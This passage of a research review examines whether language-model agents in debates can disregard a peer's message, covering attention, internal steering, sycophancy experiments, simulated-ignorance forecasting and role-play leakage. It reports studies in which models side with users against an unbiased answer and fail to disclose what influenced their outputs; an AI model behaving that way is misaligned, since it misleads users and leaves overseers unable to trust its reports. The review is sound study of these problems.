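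In these experiments, the model gets the anchor and the instruction before it answers. An agent told after a debate to disregard a peer may already have adopted the peer's number. That probably makes the number harder to ignore, but none of the experiments measures by how much.

The biggest difference is that a peer usually gives reasons as well as a number, and each can affect the answer separately. As in the cube debate, an agent could give the number no weight and still reach it through the peer's argument, so removing the number would not change the answer. Reasons can also weaken an anchor, because an agent that finds a mistake in the peer's calculation has grounds to reject the result.

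The effect of ignoring one agent also depends on the other agents. If Tom predicts 60°F and Sally predicts 76°F in a debate, their influences might cancel out and leave a third agent at about 68°F. If that agent then ignored Tom completely, its answer should move towards Sally's 76°F. A developer who expected the answer to move closer to what the agent would say alone would mistake this for a failure to ignore Tom.

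## Where does a peer's message act inside the model?

A peer's number or argument can affect an agent's answer only if the model carries information from the peer's message to the point where it produces that answer. Most language models do this mainly through attention. In open-weight models, researchers can block attention or alter the model's internal state to learn how a peer's message affects the answer and what an instruction to ignore it would have to change.

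### How attention works

A model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers. In each one, attention compares the current token with the tokens before it, gives each of them a score, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all available tokens

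The current token then receives information from the others in proportion to these weights. A layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Another part of the layer, the MLP, processes each token separately.

Models depend heavily on attention from later text back to earlier text. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) gave models reading-comprehension questions with the passage first, and blocked attention from the answer options back to the passage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 86% to 59%.

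After a disregard instruction, the agent can still draw on the peer's message at every token it writes, but the instruction can change the attention scores. Suppose the peer's message gets 30% of the weight in one attention head. If the instruction lowers the scores of the message's tokens by 2, that weight falls to 5.5%, and if it lowers them by 5, the weight falls to 0.3%. The weight never reaches exactly zero, but it can become too small to matter, so attention does not prevent the instruction from working.

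The order of the text limits what the instruction can change. The model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so an instruction at the end can't alter how the model processed the peer's message or any text between the two, including any reply the agent wrote after reading that message. An instruction at the start of the context doesn't have this limitation.

### Can a model ignore part of its context?

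Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) show in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that telling a model to ignore a statement can work in a simple case. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. The models then had to name the capital, and a pair of answers counted as correct only if the model said Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. After training on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 answered 85 to 95% of pairs correctly.

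In each model, they found a single direction in one layer's internal state that encodes whether the model follows the context or its own knowledge. Changing the state along this direction switched which one the model followed, even in versions without the extra training. So a model can have something like an internal switch that an instruction controls.

A debate is harder because the model may have no answer of its own to switch to. It can already answer that the capital of France is Paris, but Agent 1 in the cube debate couldn't solve the problem before it received Agent 3's message. Agents in a debate also usually haven't been specially trained to ignore a peer.

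Instructions can also affect different attention heads differently. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention a concept. Even when Llama-3.1-8B obeyed, a simple classifier could detect the concept in its internal state more easily than when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. On average, heads attended slightly less to the concept's words than when the prompt mentioned the concept without banning it, but some heads in the middle layers attended to them more. To obey a ban, a model probably has to keep track of what it mustn't say. An instruction to disregard a peer's answer doesn't require this, because the model may still give that answer if it would have reached it anyway.

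### Changing an answer before writing any reasoning

The most detailed evidence on how peers' messages affect an agent comes from Batra and colleagues. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral values, and safety. In their control, called reflection, agents reconsider without peers.

They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, went back to the point where the agent had read the prompt but written nothing, and forced it to pick an option immediately. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the new answer the agent eventually wrote.

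| Model | Changes in debate | Changes in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

When agents changed their answer during debate, about half to two thirds of the changes already appeared if the agent was forced to answer before writing any reasoning. Such early changes were much less common when there were no peer messages to read. When agents kept their previous answer, the forced answer matched it 97 to 99% of the time.

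Batra and colleagues ran two controls on Qwen. In the first, they inserted a neutral sentence, repeated to the length of the agent's reasoning, before forcing an answer. The gap between debate and reflection was 47 percentage points, close to the original 43, so the amount of text before the answer doesn't explain the gap. In the second, they inserted reasoning that the model had written for a different question, and the gap shrank to 4.6 points. They conclude that text that merely looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect.

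The second control is hard to interpret, though, because about two thirds of the reduction came from the reflection figure rising from 22.3% to 48.0%. The unrelated reasoning may have made the model less likely to repeat its previous answer. Many of the questions had only two options, and on those, any change of answer produces a match.

The forced answers also affect how a developer should read an agent's explanation. If an agent had already switched to D before it wrote anything, its argument for D didn't cause the switch. An agent that stays with D after being told to disregard its peer's answer may write a convincing derivation even though D came from the peer. But the instruction is also in the context before the agent writes, so it could reverse the switch just as early.

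### The peer's answer, its reasoning and its label

Batra and colleagues tested which parts of a message matter using the adoption margin, their log-probability measure of how much more likely the reader is to give the peer's answer than its own previous one. On Qwen, the full message raised the margin by 1.95, which multiplies the odds of the peer's answer over the previous one by 7. The reasoning without the final answer raised it by 1.31 (3.7 times the odds), more than the final answer alone, which raised it by 0.59 (1.8 times the odds).

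The peer's reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect of its reasoning and answer on Qwen, 60% on Gemma, and 66% on Llama for the questions about values. Some of this could be the effect of the answer, since a reader can often infer the answer from the reasoning. But an agent that took "disregard the response" to mean only the final answer would probably leave most of the peer's influence in place.

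The label on a message also affects its influence. When Batra and colleagues presented a peer's response as the model's own previous response, without changing its text, the margin moved towards that response's answer by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving a response to a different place in the prompt changed the margin by no more than 0.03.

This is a problem for an instruction given after a debate, because the agent may already have repeated the peer's answer in its own replies. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous, compared with about 36% in reflection. An instruction to disregard Agent 3 doesn't cover the agent's own replies, which may now favour Agent 3's answer more strongly than Agent 3's message does.

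Batra and colleagues also described the peer as either a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong raised the margin by 0.56 on Qwen, 0.88 on Llama and 1.91 on Gemma. Changing the status changed it by only 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description, by 0.20 on Qwen and about 1 on the other two models.

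A few words in the prompt can therefore weaken a peer's influence, which gives some reason to hope that an instruction to disregard the peer would too. But that description came before the peer's message, so it could change how the model processed the message, and an instruction at the end can't. Discounting a peer as unreliable also still leaves its answer some weight, whereas a disregard instruction is meant to leave it none.

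### Blocking attention to the peer

Batra and colleagues then blocked attention to the messages of peers who disagreed with the reader. They set the attention scores for those messages to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero, and measured the result as a share of the effect of replacing the messages with neutral text. Blocking every later token from attending to the messages, in every layer that uses attention, removed 132% of the peers' effect on Llama, 117% on Gemma and 80% on Qwen.

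They interpret shares above 100% as the whole effect. But these shares also mean the models ended up further from the peers' answer than they did with neutral text. Blocking attention to a message therefore isn't quite the same as replacing it with neutral text.

Most of the influence passed from the peer's message to the answer through the tokens in between. Blocking attention to the message only at the final token, where the model picks an option, removed about 20 to 30% of the effect. In these prompts, the reader's own previous response came after its peers' messages, so the model could attend to those messages while processing that response, even though the reader had written it before seeing them.

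This makes it harder for an instruction to remove the peer's influence. Even if the instruction makes an agent give almost no weight to the peer's message while writing a new answer, the message can still influence that answer through the tokens between the message and the instruction. The instruction would have to reduce the weight of those tokens too, or change how the model uses them. This resembles relayed influence, except that the text in between needn't repeat anything the peer wrote.

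Qwen kept about a fifth of the effect because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 are recurrent layers, which carry forward a summary of fixed size and update it at every token. In simplified form,

new summary = retained part of the old summary + information from the current token

The peer's message becomes part of this summary along with everything else the model has read. These layers have no separate connection to the message that a researcher could block. By the time the model reaches an instruction to disregard the message, the summary already contains information from it. The model might let that information fade or use it differently, but it can't just give the peer's tokens a low weight.

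A disregard instruction might therefore be less effective in models with recurrent layers, but this is conjecture. The comparison uses three models that also differ in other ways. Batra and colleagues also removed or blocked messages, but never told an agent to disregard one.

A developer could also let the model choose what to attend to. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a "focus mode" in which a model names which segments of a long input it intends to use, while the question and instructions stay visible. In a debate, each peer's message could be a segment. But all the segments are in the input before the model starts to write, so later segments might already contain information from a message the model leaves out.

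### Which layers take in peer pressure?

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, located the effect of peer pressure more precisely. They used 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly and confidently on its own. They then added to the prompt arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by a statement that all three agreed. They counted the model as swayed if its internal state at layer 25 was closer to its typical state for the wrong answer than to its typical state for the right one. By this measure, the peers swayed it on 75.75% of the questions.

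They then replaced the model's internal state at the final token with the state from a run without peers, one layer at a time, and let the later layers run as normal. Replacing the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, presumably because later layers took in the peers' influence again. The replacement started to help at layer 14, and from layer 18 on it restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. So the influence reached the final token between layers 14 and 18. It came through attention, with no measurable contribution from the MLPs. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers.

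This fits Batra and colleagues' results. The replacement shows the depth at which the influence reaches the final token. That influence could have come directly from the peers' messages or through tokens in between.

The label mattered here too. When the prompt presented the same arguments as the model's own earlier turns, the share of questions on which they swayed it rose to 97.75%. Versions of the models without instruction training were usually at least as easy to sway, so this deference doesn't seem to come mainly from training a model to please its users.

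In a related experiment, Kumarappan and Mujoo took the average difference between the model's internal states with and without peers, and subtracted it from the model's state. This lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 32.5 percentage points but raised the probability of the right answer by only 10.5. The remaining 22 points went to the other two wrong options. An agent can therefore move away from its peers' answer without returning to the one it would have given alone.

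How much influence an instruction has to remove also depends on which peer it names. When one peer argued for the right answer against three wrong peers, the wrong peers swayed the model on only 12.75% of the questions. If a developer told the model to ignore the correct peer and the instruction worked perfectly, that figure should rise to roughly 76%. Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that removing one of several agreeing peers changes little, but removing the only dissenter could change most of the answers.

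### Internal measurements with a disregard prompt

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested five system prompts, which come before the question and the peers' messages. One told the model to think first from its own knowledge and "Disregard claims about what other models have said." This is the closest available measurement of a disregard instruction's effect inside the model.

| System prompt | Questions on which the peers swayed the model |
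|---|---|
| No defence | 75.75% |
| Trust your initial judgment | 56.5% |
| Treat other models' claims as weak hints | 45.25% |
| Think from your own knowledge and disregard other models' claims | 44.25% |
| Verify any claim of consensus independently | 18.75% |
| Be skeptical of other models' claims and verify them | 10.75% |

Assuming the model would almost never have picked the wrong answer without peers, the disregard prompt removed about 42% of the peers' effect and the skeptical prompt about 86%. The disregard prompt may have done worse partly because the model couldn't follow all of it. Every prompt ended with an unfinished sentence that required an answer letter immediately, so the model couldn't think step by step first.

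The skeptical prompt's success is also hard to interpret because all the peers were wrong, so a model that deliberately avoided their answer would score well too. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the peers with a single sentence asserting the wrong answer, the skeptical prompt lowered the share only from 64% to 50.25%. The prompt's effect seems to depend on the model recognizing that a claim comes from another model or source.

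Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that the skeptical prompt changes only how the model produces its answer letter and leaves the earlier effect of peer pressure intact. They infer this because the prompt had almost no effect when they removed the unfinished sentence and measured the model's state at a different position. But they had calibrated their original measurement for the position after the unfinished sentence, so at the other position it gave 43 to 49% in all 16 main conditions, however strong the pressure was. If they used the same measurement for the skeptical prompt, poor calibration could easily explain why they found almost no effect. So it is unclear whether such a prompt reduces the effect of peer pressure between layers 14 and 18 or corrects for it later.

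### Does the agent's original answer survive?

An instruction to ignore a peer's answer would work more easily if the model still had the basis for its original answer after adopting the peer's. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for that basis using questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. After the model answered correctly alone, three peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

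Ni and Zou used a method that translates the model's internal state in selected layers into a ranking of words. When an agent had switched to its peers' answer, they checked how often the original intermediate fact was still among the top 100 words, and how often an unrelated fact of the same kind was. The original fact appeared more often by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

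They then hid the agent's first answer, in case it had served as a reminder. The differences were still 43, 29, 37 and 25 points, so the fact was present in all four models, including Llama. The model can work out Spain from the question again even while it answers Rome.

This doesn't mean that the agent still believes its original answer, or that telling it to ignore its peers would bring that answer back. When Ni and Zou strengthened the original fact inside the models, the two Qwen models returned to their first answers, but Gemma did not. The experiment also used questions the models could already answer alone. On a problem like the cube, the agent may have no correct intermediate step to recover.

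Qwen3.5-4B also gave in to its peers far more often when its own first answer was hidden, on 89% of questions compared with 8% when it could see that answer. A developer who deletes an agent's earlier replies to remove traces of one peer may therefore make the agent much more susceptible to the remaining peers.

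## Can a model work out what it would have said without information it has?

An agent told to ignore Agent 3 should give the answer it would have reached from the same question and the same other peers, without Agent 3's message. It has no record of that answer because it never produced it. Even when the agent still has the basis for its original answer, returning to it doesn't quite follow the instruction.

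An agent could do the task again without using the message, or it could predict what it would have said without it. Cui and colleagues' prompt uses the word "rethink", which asks the agent to do the task again. A prompt such as "What would you have answered if you hadn't read Agent 3's response?" asks for a prediction.

The difference matters most when the peer was right. In the cube debate, an agent that redoes the problem competently will probably reach D, because its context now contains a method that works. An agent that accurately predicts its uninformed answer has to say A, the answer from the reference run, even though it has a proof that A is wrong.

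People are bad at predicting what they would have said without information they have. Their hindsight bias, which *Lessons from Luck* (2026) traces to a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, persists even when researchers explicitly tell them to overcome it (Christian and Mazor, 2026, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*). A person can't unlearn a fact and answer again to check the prediction, but researchers can check a language model's prediction by calling the model once more with a prompt that leaves the fact out.

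### Decisions about people

Christian and Mazor made this check with 65 scenarios that each called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. A ninth, blinded version left out race and gender and used "they", with only grammatical changes to the rest of the wording. Christian and Mazor tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Both are now well behind the best models.

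They measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes":

log-odds = ln(probability of yes / probability of no)

A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", 2 means 88%, and 5 means 99.3%. The table shows the average absolute difference between a model's answer and its answer to the blinded version.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
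| Ignore all gender and race information | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewrite the scenario without race or gender, then answer | 3.81 | 7.25 |

With no instruction, the details about race and gender typically changed Qwen's odds of "yes" by a factor of about 4. The factor was about 12 when Qwen was told to ignore the details, and about 235 when it was asked what it would have decided without them. Every instruction left both models further from the answers they gave without seeing the details than no instruction did. Asking what they would have decided left them furthest away, at about twice the distance of the "ignore" prompt on a log scale.

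The same instructions partly reduced the differences between groups. To see how both can happen, suppose a model's log-odds are 0 when it is blinded to gender, +1 for women and −1 for men. The groups are 2 apart, and their average distance from the blinded answer is 1. If an instruction changes the log-odds to +3.1 for women and +2.9 for men, the groups are only 0.2 apart, but their average distance from the blinded answer is 3. The model's answers for men and women are now almost the same, but both are far from its answer for someone whose gender it doesn't know.

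In the experiment, asking the models what they would have decided made them much more likely to say "yes", particularly in scenarios where their blinded answer was "no". Both models still favored Black people under the first three instructions in the table, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of those instructions.

The bias could even reverse in individual scenarios. In one about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 with no instruction, but favored women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. Averaging over all the scenarios could easily hide this overcorrection.

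These distances may partly reflect differences between the prompts other than the details about race and gender. Each scenario had only one blinded prompt, so the instructed and blinded answers came from different wordings. For Qwen, the experimenters also wrote the start of the reply, which changed with the instruction. As with the warning to disregard earlier scores, a fairer reference run would include the same instruction. Adding "Ignore all gender and race information" to a blinded scenario would be easy and would show how much of the shift comes from the sentence itself.

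A large change in log-odds doesn't necessarily change a decision. Raising the log-odds of "yes" from 5 to 10 increases its chance from 99.3% to 99.995%. The averages don't show how many decisions changed.

### Why rewriting the scenario failed

The last row of the table comes from a method that sounds similar to real blinding. After showing the model the full scenario, the user asked it to rewrite the text without race or gender. The experimenters supplied a correct rewrite as the model's reply, so a poor rewrite couldn't explain the failure. The user then asked the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer from the rewritten text alone.

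Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect on the answers. But the answers were further from the blinded ones than when the models were simply told to ignore those details. GPT-4.1 now said "yes" too often, and Qwen said "no" too often.

The original scenario was still in the context, so it could influence how the model processed later text. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the model no longer treated the groups very differently. The eight versions also shared a conversation about removing race and gender, which a fresh copy of the model would not have seen. The models may have taken that conversation as a sign that the decision was about discrimination and adjusted their answers for everyone. Christian and Mazor didn't test this explanation.

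A developer might try the same thing in a debate by asking an agent to summarize the discussion without Agent 3's message and then answer from the summary. That message would still be in the agent's context, along with the request to leave it out. Sending the summary to a fresh copy of the model avoids both problems, provided nothing in the summary came from Agent 3.

### Disputes between the user and someone else

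The second experiment tested sycophancy using 60 disputes, such as one between roommates who disagree about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt contained both parties' full accounts, one labeled as the user's side and the other as "their side", and a question about which party the model sided with. Christian and Mazor swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, which made 240 prompts in total. They measured how much the log-odds of siding with a party rose when that party was the user.

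With no instruction, the rise averaged 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Qwen's rise stayed above 11 with every instruction. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with instructions to ignore which party was the user or to answer as if it didn't know. These instructions removed roughly 30 to 70% of the average effect for GPT-4.1, a better result than in the scenarios about race and gender.

The average understates the errors, though. GPT-4.1 favored the user in most disputes and the other party in some, so errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. That cancellation doesn't help a user who loses a dispute unfairly.

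An instruction not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favor had a different effect on GPT-4.1, moving its average from +9.3 to −5.9. The model then sided against people because they were the user. Unlike the other two instructions, this one states the direction of the expected error. This is only one result from one model, but if stating the direction is why GPT-4.1 overcorrected, a developer should ask the agent to disregard Agent 3 rather than use a prompt such as "Agent 3 may have misled you."

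### Asking a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor also let the models test what they would have said without the information, instead of predicting it. They provided a tool that sends a prompt to a blinded copy, a fresh instance of the same model with none of the earlier conversation. The model writes the prompt, and the tool returns the copy's answer to the original conversation.

Nobody told the models when to use the tool. In the scenarios about people, the models almost never used it without an instruction to set information aside. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, Qwen used it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%.

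The models didn't always blind the copy properly. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but 18 to 33% of its calls still included gendered pronouns, as did 65 to 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model left out the question, as though the copy could read the earlier conversation. In the disputes, Qwen almost never used the tool, while GPT-4.1 used it 20 to 70% of the time but often gave the copy too little information.

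To find out what the models would do with a correct result, the experimenters wrote the calls themselves and inserted the copy's answer into the conversation. They calculated the final chance of "yes" as

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes, given that the copy said yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes, given that the copy said no)

Suppose the copy says "yes" 70% of the time, and the model says "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" from the copy and 10% of the time after a "no". The model then says "yes" 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5% of the time overall, almost as often as the copy. A model that always followed the copy would match its rate exactly.

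In the scenarios about people, both models mostly followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than they were with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. In the disputes, both models accepted the copy's answer more often when it favored the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the answers that favored the user and 76% of those that didn't, and Qwen accepted 94% and 89%. (The paper also gives 85% for Qwen overall, which must come from a different calculation, since it is lower than both.) Sycophancy was much weaker than with instructions alone, but still statistically significant.

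Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they sided with the user despite having an unbiased answer. Overriding the copy leaves a visible record, which ordinary bias doesn't.

But the pattern doesn't show that the bias was deliberate. A model that simply combined the copy's answer with its own biased leaning would also accept favorable answers more often.

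A developer can avoid overriding by using the copy's answer directly. In a debate, this is a reference run with the peer's message deleted, so that message can still affect the copy through any remaining messages it influenced.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Researchers who test forecasting also want models to ignore what they know, because waiting for real events takes months or years. They could instead ask about past events and tell the model to answer as of an earlier date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before any model's training data ended, and the other 276 were settled after every model's training data ended. The prompt told the models to use only information from before January 1, 2023.

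They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models should have scored about equally well on both sets of questions. It closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets overall, with 91% closed on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models' training data contains so much more about elections and wars.

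Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. In more than 98% of the cases checked, their reasoning didn't mention later events, yet the forecasts were still too accurate. So a developer can't conclude that an agent has ignored a peer just because its reasoning never mentions the peer.

Three of the nine models had special training in reasoning. With the instruction, their gap averaged 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six. With step-by-step prompts, the averages rose to 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues suggest that this training encourages a model to justify an outcome it already knows, because it rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow the rules. They didn't test that explanation, and three models are too few to separate the effect of the training from other differences between the models, such as how many outcomes each one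 remembers.

The two sets contained different questions, so the later ones might just have been harder. Li and colleagues checked this in two main ways:

- **People's forecasts:** early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. That difference of 0.011 is about 15% of the models' average gap under the instruction.
- **Models with different training dates:** on questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither could know, the two models scored about the same.

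Difficulty could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Other studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), telling a model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date worked on about 82.5% of direct questions about later facts, but on only 19.2% of questions where a later event had affected the answer. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them hadn't happened yet. Two reasoning models did much better on this second type of question, succeeding on 48 to 72%.

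Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success on indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. Having it first restate the cutoff in a short sentence raised success to 64.6%. They suspect that longer reasoning brings up facts the model is supposed to leave out. Reasoning could help an agent work out what it would conclude without certain information, or remind it of that information, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

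The difficulty with indirect questions matters for debates because an agent may find it easy to avoid repeating "Agent 3 says D" but much harder to drop a conclusion it reached with Agent 3's help.

### Pretending never to have heard of a product

Some companies use language models to simulate survey respondents, including people who know nothing about the product. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested how well five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, simulate such people. They paired each real but obscure item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". The prompt described a person who had little relevant knowledge and had never heard of the item.

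Two of the models, in character, had to say whether they knew 24 of the real items, and in 96 answers each they never claimed to. But the five models' ratings still reflected some knowledge of the real items. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on average than invented ones, and the difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across models.

For real items with a bad record, the average difference was only 0.08 points because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Models rated these items 0.36 points below the invented ones when the question asked fairly directly about the known problem, such as whether a household chemical was safe, but 0.44 points above them when the question was less direct, such as whether the person would buy from a company. In the indirect cases, a real name may have seemed more trustworthy than an invented one, despite the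 bad record.

These effects are small compared with those for models playing an expert, which rated good items at least 2.8 points higher than bad ones. Some of the effect could also come from the names themselves, because an invented word can look less natural than a real one even to someone who knows neither. Still, the experiment suggests that asking an agent whether it has ignored a peer is unreliable, because a model can correctly say that its character doesn't know something and still give ratings that depend on it.

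### Hiding something that is in the prompt

The models in these forecasting and survey tests got the information from training. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) put the information in the prompt, which is closer to a peer's message. In one scene, a character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. Another character then asks what the mechanics said. The model playing the first character can read the Spanish, but its reply shouldn't reveal the mirror or the warehouse.

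Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the share of replies that mentioned the twin's fact from the share that mentioned the scene's own. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. Most of these models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could perceive, but they didn't apply that restriction in their replies.

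Recent commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at or below 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points for an unknown language when the prompt only listed the languages the character spoke, but 3 points with more reasoning effort. These results are the best evidence so far that a current model can keep information in its prompt out of its answer, and a reason not to apply the results for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 directly to newer models.

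However, success could depend on details that shouldn't matter. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene's data changed. Changing several such details together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21 points. If a disregard instruction works in one debate format, developers should therefore test it again after changing the format.

The main tests also counted only replies that named the hidden object or place. In a separate test of four open-weight models, the character had to choose where to search, and the hidden fact changed that choice by 49 to 63 points. The commercial models did not take this test, so they may be better at not repeating a secret than at not using it. Replacing each hidden event with what the character could observe eliminated the leaks in the open-weight models, and they still used the information they were allowed to use.

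### How much of this applies to a peer's message?

A developer can delete a peer's message but not a fact learned in training. Li and colleagues therefore had to compare different questions, and Lee and colleagues had to invent products, whereas a developer studying a debate can ask the same question with and without the message. The agent can also identify the message more easily, because it has a name on it and a fixed place in the context, while facts from training often have no date attached. So an agent might ignore a peer more successfully than it ignores an election result, at least until other agents repeat what the peer said.

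A peer's message also differs from race and gender because it can contain an argument that makes a problem solvable, while a loan decision is no harder without the applicant's race or gender. To respond as it would have without the argument, an agent has to judge whether it would have found the solution alone. No model had to make that judgment in these experiments, though Lu and colleagues' judges made a related prediction about the performance of other agents.

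In the forecasting results, models that knew the outcome stayed too accurate after they were told to ignore it. If the same thing happens in debates, agents will tend to keep a peer's correct answers, especially those they can verify, and drop the wrong ones more easily. A developer would then underestimate how much good peers contribute. Cui and colleagues' math debates fit this pattern, since the weak agents kept most of the accuracy they had gained from the strong agent after the prompt told them to disregard that agent.

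## What evidence would show that the influence is gone?

Suppose a developer tells one agent, Cy, to disregard the response of another agent, Ann, and Cy replies that it has done so. Cy's reasoning never mentions Ann, its answer has changed, and the group is as accurate as it is in debates without Ann. Ann's response could still have affected Cy's answer. To find out whether it did, the developer has to compare many of Cy's answers given under the instruction with many from debates in which Ann was absent.

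### Why the obvious signs aren't enough

A model can misreport what influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that planted sentences in models' reasoning that told them to leave an expected item out of their answers. One told the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. According to the title, the planted text shaped the answers, but the models didn't report it. Cy's statement that it ignored Ann is therefore weak evidence that her answer had no influence.

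As the forecasting tests showed, reasoning that never mentions Ann doesn't prove that her answer's influence is gone either. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether 12 reasoning models admit to using hints, tested whether a hint had an effect by checking if the model's answer moved to the hinted option, rather than by relying on its reasoning. Averaged over several types of hint, the answer moved 20.2% of the time for the least susceptible model and 44.6% for the most susceptible.

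A model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the other agent's answer. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same prompt three times on each of 198 difficult science questions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. Of the answers that changed after agents saw their peers' positions, 55% also changed when the same agents reconsidered alone. On one set of questions, reconsidering alone changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers but 74% of Qwen3-Plus's.

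A group's accuracy can stay the same even when its answers change. In a hypothetical example, a group answers 100 questions after debating them without Ann, and answers them again after debating them with Ann and being told to disregard her.

| | Right under the instruction | Wrong under the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right without Ann | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong without Ann | 10 | 30 |

The group's answers can change even when its accuracy does not, so equal accuracy does not show that the instruction worked perfectly. The group gets 60 of the 100 questions right each time, but ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right. It may also give different wrong answers to some of the 30 questions it gets wrong both times. If it does so on six of them, 26 of the 100 answers differ.

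Changes to individual answers can cancel out and leave accuracy the same. Hao and colleagues compared majority votes on 4,900 questions after agents had reconsidered alone and after they had read their peers' full reasoning. Accuracy was 77.35% both times, although the peers' reasoning had made 107 answers right and 107 wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared models with versions compressed to use less memory. The two had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

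Some of the 26 differences would probably occur anyway, because two debates without Ann can also end in different answers. A good test has to separate this variation from the influence that remains after the instruction.

### Building the test

The developer first decides whether Ann's absence means rerunning the debate without her or only deleting her message, since the two can lead to different answers. To measure her contribution, the developer should compare the instructed run with a reference run that excludes her from the start. Both runs should end with the same request, apart from the words about Ann. With Cui and colleagues' prompt, both would ask the agents to "rethink this question", but only the instructed run would tell them to disregard anyone.

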